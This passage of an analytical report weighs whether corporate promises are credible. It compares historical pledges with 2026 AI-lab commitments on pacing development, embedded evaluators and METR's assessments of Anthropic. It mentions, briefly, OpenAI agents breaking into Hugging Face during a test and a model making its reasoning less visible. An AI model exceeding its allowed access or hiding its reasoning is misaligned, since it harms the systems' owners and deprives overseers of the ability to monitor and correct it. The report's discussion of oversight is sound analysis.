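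Rajgopal bluntly questioned the value of commitments that nobody can enforce. Columbia Business School's summary of the study of signatories includes the line "Why bother with it?" The summary suggests that customers are the best remaining check, and cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour. But customers can only boycott a company if they have heard about its failure.

#### Measuring greenwashing

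In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) tried to measure how far companies' environmental talk exceeds their performance, using 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities. For each company, they took a score for the quality of its climate disclosure in 2023 relative to its sector and subtracted a score for its emissions per euro of revenue. A large positive gap suggests greenwashing.

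Companies that used more renewable energy, or put more of their investment into environmental projects, had smaller gaps. Outside validation of a company's climate targets made no detectable difference, and neither did the number of financial analysts following the company. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki read this as support for signalling theory, because buying clean energy costs money, unlike publishing a target. However, the renewable-energy result is partly built into the measure, because switching to renewable electricity lowers the emissions used to calculate the gap.

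The more useful finding for readers of essays is that such verdicts can change with the measure used. Membership of a leading share index, such as the FTSE 100, was the strongest predictor of a wide gap. That effect disappeared when Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki replaced the disclosure score with another agency's rating of the same companies. The two versions of the gap correlated at only 0.54. Anyone who claims to have measured a company's hypocrisy should therefore show that a second measure gives the same result.

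Similar methods now exist for claims about AI. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) compares what 4,892 Chinese listed companies say about their AI with their patents, recruitment, research spending and computing equipment. This can expose a company that exaggerates what it has already built, but it can't show whether a company that really has powerful AI will be careful with it.

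### Five histories

#### The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement", 1954

On 4 January 1954, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised a research committee, led by a scientist of national repute, to investigate tobacco and health.

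The companies were under pressure to respond because researchers had reported weeks earlier that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, and tobacco shares had fallen. The heads of the companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which helped write the advertisement.

The companies kept their specific promises. They set up the committee, appointed a well-known geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, as its scientific director, and eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research. Much of that money went to questions that had little to do with whether smoking causes cancer, and for decades the companies cited the need for more research as a reason to doubt that it does. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

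Some of the warning signs were in the advertisement. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", although the committee was supposed to find out whether that was true. The companies would also pay for the research, and they did not say what they would do if it confirmed the danger.

#### Amazon's first shareholder letter, 1997

In his 1997 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos said Amazon would put long-term market leadership ahead of short-term profit and "short-term Wall Street reactions", so investors who disagreed could invest elsewhere.

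Amazon largely did as Bezos had said. It did not report a full-year profit until 2003, by which time it had lost about $3 billion, and it continued to accept thin margins while it built warehouses, a delivery service and a cloud-computing business. It wavered once, in January 2001, when it cut 1,300 jobs and promised an operating profit, on its own preferred measure, by the end of that year. Its share price had by then fallen more than 80 per cent from its peak in the dot-com crash.

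Readers of Amazon's 1997 shareholder letter had reason to think it was reliable. The fastest-growing companies had an advantage in online retail, so a strategy of growth served Amazon's interests as Bezos understood them. He owned about two fifths of the company and would be hard to remove. He also told shareholders what they would have to give up, which most corporate letters avoid. A company that planned to please investors every quarter would have had little reason to publish that. However, investors in 1998 were happy to buy shares in growing companies that made no profit, so the letter did Amazon little harm until the crash.

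In 2021 Bezos promised in the same annual letter that Amazon would become "Earth's Safest Place to Work". Three years later, Senate investigators reported that its warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, a comparison that Amazon disputed. This time the promise could conflict with the fast deliveries the business depended on.

#### Google's founders' letter, 2004

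Larry Page and Sergey Brin put a letter to future shareholders in the prospectus for Google's share offering. They wrote that Google would not forecast quarterly profits, that they would keep control through shares with ten votes each, and that the company would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". They described Google's search results as unbiased and said the company took no payment for including a site in them.

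The parts about control and forecasts proved accurate. Page and Brin still had a majority of the votes twenty years later, and Google never began issuing quarterly profit forecasts.

Google kept less closely to the parts about search. In 2012 it began charging shops to appear in its product search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for giving its own shopping service an illegal advantage in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google's conduct in China partly fit the line about forgoing gains. In 2010 it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine and gave up most of its position in that market, though it had agreed to the censorship only four years before.

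Google's founders, Brin and Page, warned in a 1998 academic paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". By 2004, advertising supplied nearly all of Google's revenue.

#### Zuckerberg's essay on privacy, 2019

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg published "A Privacy-Focused Vision for Social Networking". Facebook, as Meta was then called, was recovering from a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Four months later the company agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over privacy violations. In the essay, Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook lacked a strong reputation for protecting privacy. He said that over the next few years it would encrypt its messaging services so that not even Facebook could read the messages, make content less permanent, and let people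 send messages between its apps.

Facebook Messenger began encrypting personal messages by default in December 2023, nearly five years after Zuckerberg promised it. The company went ahead despite opposition from the American, British and Australian governments, which said encryption would make it harder to catch people who abuse children. The company never made encryption the default on Instagram. It introduced messaging between Messenger and Instagram in 2020 and withdrew it in 2023.

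None of this made Meta a privacy-focused company in the ordinary sense. It kept tracking people's activity to sell advertising, and in December 2025 it began using their conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads to show them. A careful reader could have predicted this in 2019. Advertising brought in about 98 per cent of Facebook's revenue. Encrypting messages barely affected that business, and the essay proposed no change to how the company targeted ads.

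#### BP's plan to shrink, 2020

In August 2020 BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, announced that the company would cut its oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030, from about 2.6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and raise its spending on low-carbon energy tenfold, to $5 billion a year. No large oil company had made a comparable promise. BP halved its dividend the same day.

The price of oil had collapsed in the pandemic, and many analysts thought demand might never fully recover, so a smaller oil business looked prudent as well as virtuous. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, prices soared, and BP made a record profit of nearly $28 billion in 2022. In February 2023 it reduced the planned production cut to 25 per cent. Looney left that September for unrelated reasons. In February 2025, with the activist investor Elliott holding a large stake, Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss,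 abandoned the cut. BP now planned to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and to reduce its low-carbon investment by more than $5 billion a year.

BP's history should have worried readers, since it had adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" around 2000 and left the solar business about a decade later. The 40 per cent target also excluded a large amount of output, BP's share of production at the Russian oil company Rosneft. BP was telling investors to expect returns of 8 to 10 per cent on renewables, less than it could usually earn from oil. Even the dividend cut was a weaker signal than it looked, because BP had just lost $16.8 billion in one quarter and might have had to cut the dividend anyway.

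### Which statements held up?

The fairest comparison is between single promises, because most of these texts contained some that the company kept and some that it did not.

| Promise | In the company's interest? | Written into its governance? | Date? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco: fund research on smoking | Yes, it bought time | Yes, a committee | No | Kept in form |
| Tobacco: put health first | No | No | No | Broken |
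| Amazon: growth before profit | Yes | Partly, through Bezos's stake | No | Largely kept |
| Google: founders keep control | Yes, for the founders | Yes | No | Kept |
| Google: unbiased search, no paid inclusion | Less and less | No | No | Partly broken |
| Facebook: encrypt messages | Roughly neutral | No | "Next few years" | Kept late, in part |
| Facebook: become privacy-focused | No | No | No | Not done |
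| BP: cut output by 40 per cent | Only while oil was cheap | No | 2030 | Dropped |

The best predictor of whether a company kept a promise was how well the promise fit its business. The companies kept the promises that served them, at least in form, and broke or weakened the ones that cost them money. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since BP's interests are easier to identify now than they were in 2020. BP's plan may well have been sincere and, at that summer's oil prices, sensible. Readers can therefore judge a promise better by asking whether it would still suit the company if its market changed, as well as whether it suits the company today.

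The same test limits what we can learn from a kept promise. Amazon's letter predicted the company's behavior very well, but it was little help in judging whether Bezos would sacrifice anything for others, because following it didn't require him to. If Huang's support for open models lasts, that will likewise show mainly that Nvidia still sells chips to the people who use them.

Writing a promise into governance works, but companies have tended to choose the wrong promises. Google's voting structure was legally binding and lasted, but it protected the founders' freedom to act, so no outsider could make them keep the rest of the letter. The tobacco committee shows the risk of relying on a body that the company pays for and appoints. BP's board approved its strategy, and 88 per cent of shareholders' votes supported the climate plan in an advisory ballot in 2022, but BP still changed it nine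 months later. A promise needs someone other than its author who can stop the company from going back on it. Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence fits this, since the Roundtable's signatories gave nobody new any power over them.

The predictive value of measurable dates is harder to judge. The five histories contain only one target with a firm date, and BP abandoned it. But most companies met their climate targets, nearly all of which had dates. A date clearly helps outsiders notice a failure. BP had to announce both of its retreats, whereas no one can name the day the tobacco companies stopped putting health first. But a date doesn't ensure that a company is punished for failing, as the 88 companies that missed their climate targets show. Investors even rewarded BP for its first retreat, sending its shares up about 8 per cent that day.

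An essay's omissions may be a better warning than anything in it. The tobacco companies did not say what they would do if cigarettes proved deadly, and Zuckerberg did not say what would happen to targeted advertising. Both left out the part of the promise that would have cost the company most. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay on superintelligence, which never uses the word "advertising", has the same gap.

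### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Lists like this over-represent famous failures. People remember the Frank Statement because it was a scandal, but they rarely write about a company that promised to pay its suppliers within 30 days and did. Five cases chosen because they were interesting can suggest which features to look for, but they can't show how likely companies are to keep a promise. The climate study is a better source for that, though its figure of roughly 60 per cent applies to targets that companies chose for themselves and that were mostly cheap to meet.

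A statement may also follow a change already under way. Facebook had owned WhatsApp, which encrypted every message, for years before Zuckerberg wrote about privacy, and Amazon was already sacrificing profit for growth when Bezos announced this as a principle. In such cases the statement did not cause the conduct, which matters to someone deciding whether to press companies for more pledges. The statement can still help someone predict what a company will do, because it reports a real change.

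AI companies grow faster than any of these. BP took two and a half years to discover that its promise had become expensive. An AI company can go from one leading model to the next in a few months, and the revenue it would lose by delaying a release can multiply within a year. Even sincere promises will probably go out of date faster as a result.

Control has the opposite effect. Elliott could put pressure on BP because BP's shareholders could replace its directors. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority on most questions, so an impatient investor could not easily force either company to abandon an expensive promise. Their leaders are closer to the position of Bezos or Google's founders, so the leaders' character matters more. Neither company could plausibly blame shareholders for a reversal.

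The stakes differ too, and this gives some support to the trusting reading. Smoking harmed the tobacco companies' customers over decades in which the companies prospered. If Amodei and Hassabis are right about the worst risks, a disaster could destroy their companies and kill them and their families, which gives them a selfish reason for caution that no tobacco executive had. But that reason is weaker for an executive who thinks a less careful rival will build the same system anyway. The stakes also make errors harder to repair. A company that breaks a promise about a sufficiently dangerous model may not get a second attempt, unlike one that misses its 2020 emissions target and can try again for 2030.

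## What followed the 2026 essays that called for slower AI development?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had started to carry out the one firm promise in these essays, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it had not promised to do. The leading companies had not agreed to the bigger proposal, that they slow down together, and were still discussing how to measure progress.

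### The July petition

The petition that AI companies' staff published on 28 July did not commit their employers to anything. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 listed signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By automated development they meant AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

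Amodei signed the petition, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Signing required little, and an employee whose boss has also signed takes little risk. The petition is therefore weak evidence of what any company would give up for safety, though it does show that worry had spread across companies that agree on little else.

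The petition may also have made the next steps easier. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A company that would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do too, gains from seeing their chief scientists sign the same petition. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. The obstacle, according to Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, is that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

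### Three steps and one promise

Amodei turned the request into a plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons why the industry had to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in July, AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Amodei thought that more capable agents that disregarded limits in the same way could do catastrophic damage.

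He had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023. The models of that time were so weak, he wrote, that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were capable enough to learn from, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
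2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Amodei wrote, "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," referring only to the evaluators. That sentence does well on the six-point test because it specifies who will do what and when, and outsiders can see at least part of the result. Anthropic cannot carry out the other two steps alone, so they are policy positions.

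The plan also required less of Anthropic than its title suggests. Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he did not restore the promise to pause alone that Anthropic had withdrawn in February. He also thought democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China without falling behind. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could give up at most nine months in total.

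The third step contained several possible agreements, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

### Three replies in nine hours

Three competitors endorsed the essay the day it was published, at times listed in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after publication. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

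Musk's three words left open whether SpaceXAI would admit evaluators or slow anything down. Hassabis didn't commit Google DeepMind to anything either. His colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, soon called the proposal worth considering but wanted more discussion of how it would work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. Altman went furthest, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would do the same, but ABC News reported no date for this. Musk, Hassabis and Altman did not say how much their companies would slow down, who would measure it, or what would happen if a competitor didn't slow down.

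Berkowitz wrote that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", which overstates what they said. Agreeing was also easy that weekend because the midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to be seen acting on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. Berkowitz suggested that public caution might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen. A careless company would have agreed under that pressure as readily as a careful one, so we can learn very little from the replies about which companies are careful. The replies did carry some legal risk, as the antitrust suit showed six days later.

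That evening, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Sacks was right that a voluntary sacrifice would be better evidence of sincerity than a request for rules. But refusing would not prove bad faith, because a company that sincerely believes slowing down only works if everyone does it has a reason not to go first.

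Hanley and Rao distrust the request for an antitrust exemption and set out how to structure safety talks until Washington leads. Altman's remark that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption supports their view, but the suit shows that the companies have reason to worry about legal risk, at least for an agreement on the speed of development.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio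 and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

By then Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is much looser than Amodei's, since a company could arguably satisfy it by hiring a firm to test each model for two weeks before release, without letting anyone see how it trains its models. The accord added little to what Anthropic had already promised. It may matter more for signatories that had promised less, because officials can now ask them who their evaluator is. But a signature doesn't help readers distinguish careful companies from careless ones if both sign.

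Anthropic's promise partly described something it was already doing. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had started a month before the essay, so Anthropic already knew what hosting evaluators involved, which makes the promise a weaker signal than it looked. But a company that admits evaluators before the public is watching is probably not doing it just for publicity. The essay also strengthened the commitment, because ending the arrangement would now embarrass Anthropic.

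### What METR published, and what Anthropic removed

METR published two reports on 5 November. In the first, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny, they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and they guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

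This supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, although METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed what Anthropic published in August about the danger of AI doing AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR was less cautious, writing that it looked as if Anthropic's AI had already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is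 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote in private. The public risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, and nobody outside the company would have known this without METR.

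#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it had freely shared its main conclusions about risk but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

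Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a company that wants the industry to slow down shouldn't give its rivals a guide to going faster. But a careless company with something to hide would give the same reason, so the redactions alone are not evidence for either explanation. With the text redacted, readers can't check METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, which makes METR's independence much more important.

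In the earlier pledge example, a careless company stayed silent only if the chance of detection was above one half. If journalists and former staff would catch a broken promise 30 per cent of the time, and embedded evaluators would independently catch it half the time, the combined chance is 65 per cent, which is enough to deter the company. But if redactions leave half of the evaluators' discoveries too vague to act on, the chance falls to 47.5 per cent, and the false promise becomes slightly profitable again.

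The right to publish conclusions is therefore at least as important as the access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the METR team it admitted in October. A careless company would have a strong reason to refuse that term, so Anthropic's acceptance of it makes the arrangement a better signal than either the access or the essay alone.

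#### Can guests check their host?

Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote but argued that the AI industry should not police itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens heavy fines. He thought a closer comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

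Karpf's most practical objection was about pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic and does similar work for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there. Paying evaluators as well as Anthropic's staff would solve that problem, but the money would probably have to come from Anthropic or its investors.

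Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that the rules for accountants would treat some of these ties as conflicts of interest.

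METR's conduct answers part of this. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's AI models, which it mostly used to analyse data. In May, before any of its staff had a desk at Anthropic, METR published a review of an earlier risk report from the company, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). The November reports were also uncomfortable for Anthropic because they came out two weeks before its shares began trading, and in them METR disagreed with the company's account of its own threshold.

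Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Evaluators may still hope for a future job, though, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. Only a law could fix the second problem. Karpf's contrast with banks is a little unfair on this point, because Amodei had called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. But until a law exists, METR stays at Anthropic's invitation, and two and a half full-time people are not many for a company of that size.

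### The second essay and the delayed model

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop", though Anthropic alone decides whether that condition is met.

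Two of Amodei's positions on the law went against what a large company might be expected to want. He wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, although a single national standard would be simpler to comply with. He also wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this line in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with both positions. Amodei's call for regulation in June had carried little risk for Anthropic, because nobody expected it to succeed soon. By the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei's new requests therefore had a better chance of success, which made them a somewhat stronger signal.

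#### Six weeks

The most important news in the essay was that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. According to Lotz, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

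If that account is right, the delay is the clearest case of voluntary pacing so far. It also goes beyond what Anthropic had told investors. Mowshowitz reads its S-1 to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, but here it slowed down alone. The delay at least partly meets Sacks's challenge.

The delay has other possible explanations. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic's business as well as the public, so even a careless company might wait to protect them. Better alignment makes a model easier to sell, and Anthropic may also have been short of chips. Rijo reported that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter, and a company in that position might have put off a large training run anyway. If it used the idle chips to serve customers, it lost less than six weeks' work to the delay.

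Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice, but they have some reason to believe it happened. A false claim about a specific past event carries legal risk, and that risk grew once anyone could buy Anthropic's shares. Evaluators with access to the company's training plans could also contradict such a claim. These safeguards do little to verify Amodei's stated motive.

Six weeks is also small compared with the acceleration that METR found. At twice its earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 104 weeks. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, that figure would have been 92, which is still almost 1.8 times the earlier rate.

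#### A two-week wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called this experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

Anthropic's promise to use the old model for two more weeks is a very small step. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one did, Anthropic gives up just under three days' worth of progress. The promise is more valuable as a trial of the method, because embedded evaluators can check what Anthropic does and for how long. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end an experiment without breaking its word.

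#### Recruits who enforce promises

Amodei also explained how he expects one company's caution to spread to others. When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This fits the evidence that AI companies respond to criticism mainly when it affects hiring.

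Mowshowitz liked the idea but pointed out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they care about them. Their explanations are therefore cheap talk too, and may give rival companies a false impression of what recruits want. He had a larger objection to the strategy. Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's example may not justify the extra speed.

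### OpenAI's share offering and its proposed limits

OpenAI's most expensive act may have been its decision not to go public in 2026. Altman reported the decision in an interview released on the day of Amodei's first essay. According to Berkowitz, he explained that the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it in private. An offering could have raised a great deal of money for chips, but a public company's shareholders might object to expensive caution, so Altman may have given up the money to keep his freedom to slow down.

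But a company that cared little about safety might also have put off going public, because it was a bad time for OpenAI to do so. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face break-in in its registration statement, and investors could have sued over any mistake there. Anthropic was about to compete for the same investors' money. OpenAI could also keep raising money privately, and Altman ruled out an offering only for the rest of the year, which had less than four months left.

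Comparing the two companies' decisions about going public can mislead, because the same decision can be right for one and wrong for the other for reasons unrelated to safety. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". By that test Altman was the more worried of the two, although Karpf thinks that Altman, unlike Amodei, doesn't believe what he says.

OpenAI had also withdrawn a model, saying after the break-in that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research system involved and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI lost the use of one of its more capable systems, but said it had never intended to release it. Several outside experts had told Fortune that the incident might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Here too, the company decides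 when its own pledge applies, and by late July, Nolan reported, OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident had crossed that threshold.

#### A limit, and how to measure it

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

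The proposal is more specific than Altman's reply in September because it includes a yardstick suggested by Pachocki, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, even before a company knows everything a model can do.

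Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much better at hacking or research that way without predicting text any better, so two companies could report the same perplexity even if one had a far more dangerous model.

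This matters for signalling as well as for safety, because a careless company gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit it can easily get around. Accepting the limit would therefore not show that a company is careful. Both companies may also have selfish reasons for their positions, since OpenAI chose the measure and Anthropic might do better on another one. Readers can judge Kaplan's objection without settling that question, because they can test an argument about measurement on its merits, which they can't do with a promise.

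OpenAI has so far given up nothing by making its proposal, because the limits would apply only after competitors agreed to them. Kaplan gave up slightly more by publishing figures that competitors can use. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has announced a number at which it would stop.

### The models that came out in the meantime

The companies kept releasing stronger models throughout these months.

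| Date in 2026 | On slowing down | New models |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Staff petition | |
| By mid-September | | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay and three replies | |
| Late September | | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| November | METR's reports on Anthropic | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's proposal | |

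Anthropic released Opus 5.5 about two weeks after Amodei wrote that the industry had to slow down. Fable 5.2 followed about six weeks later. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable completed 41.3 per cent of the real freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21 per cent for Opus.

In September, Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who had signed the July petition, wrote that OpenAI's Astra showed a worrying decline in how openly it displays its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, they thought that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep that reasoning readable and that regulation could help. Their employer competes with OpenAI, but other researchers can check their claim about Astra by examining the model. Shah and Dragan did not ask for a halt either. They thought companies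 could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

The releases in the table show that no company treated the situation as an emergency, but they are weak evidence that the calls for pacing were empty. A company usually starts training a model months before releasing it, so most of these releases probably reflect decisions made before the September essay. Holding back a finished model would also have done little about the danger that worried Amodei most, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

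A better test is when companies begin their next large training runs and what they do with the results before release. Outsiders can rarely see either. Evaluators now can at Anthropic, and the public could learn the dates if the company lets the evaluators publish them.

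## Do the executives believe what they write?

Evaluators can't check a chief executive's beliefs directly, as they can the start of a training run, so the best evidence they have is old interviews, private emails and changes in what executives say publicly. This evidence suggests that most leaders who warn about AI and most who dismiss the danger believe what they say, though people who fear AI may still race to build it.

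People arguing about sincerity tend to confuse whether the author believes a claim, whether it helps the company, and whether it is true. A roofer who says that your roof needs replacing will profit if you agree, but may still believe it and may be right. Altman's 2025 forecast that AI would produce new insights in 2026 was good publicity for OpenAI, but he also had inside reasons to believe it, and it came true. When a statement benefits its author, readers should look for other evidence, but they can't conclude from the benefit alone that the author is lying or wrong.

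### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is merely a commercial tactic "a convenient line" for people who want AI to develop faster.

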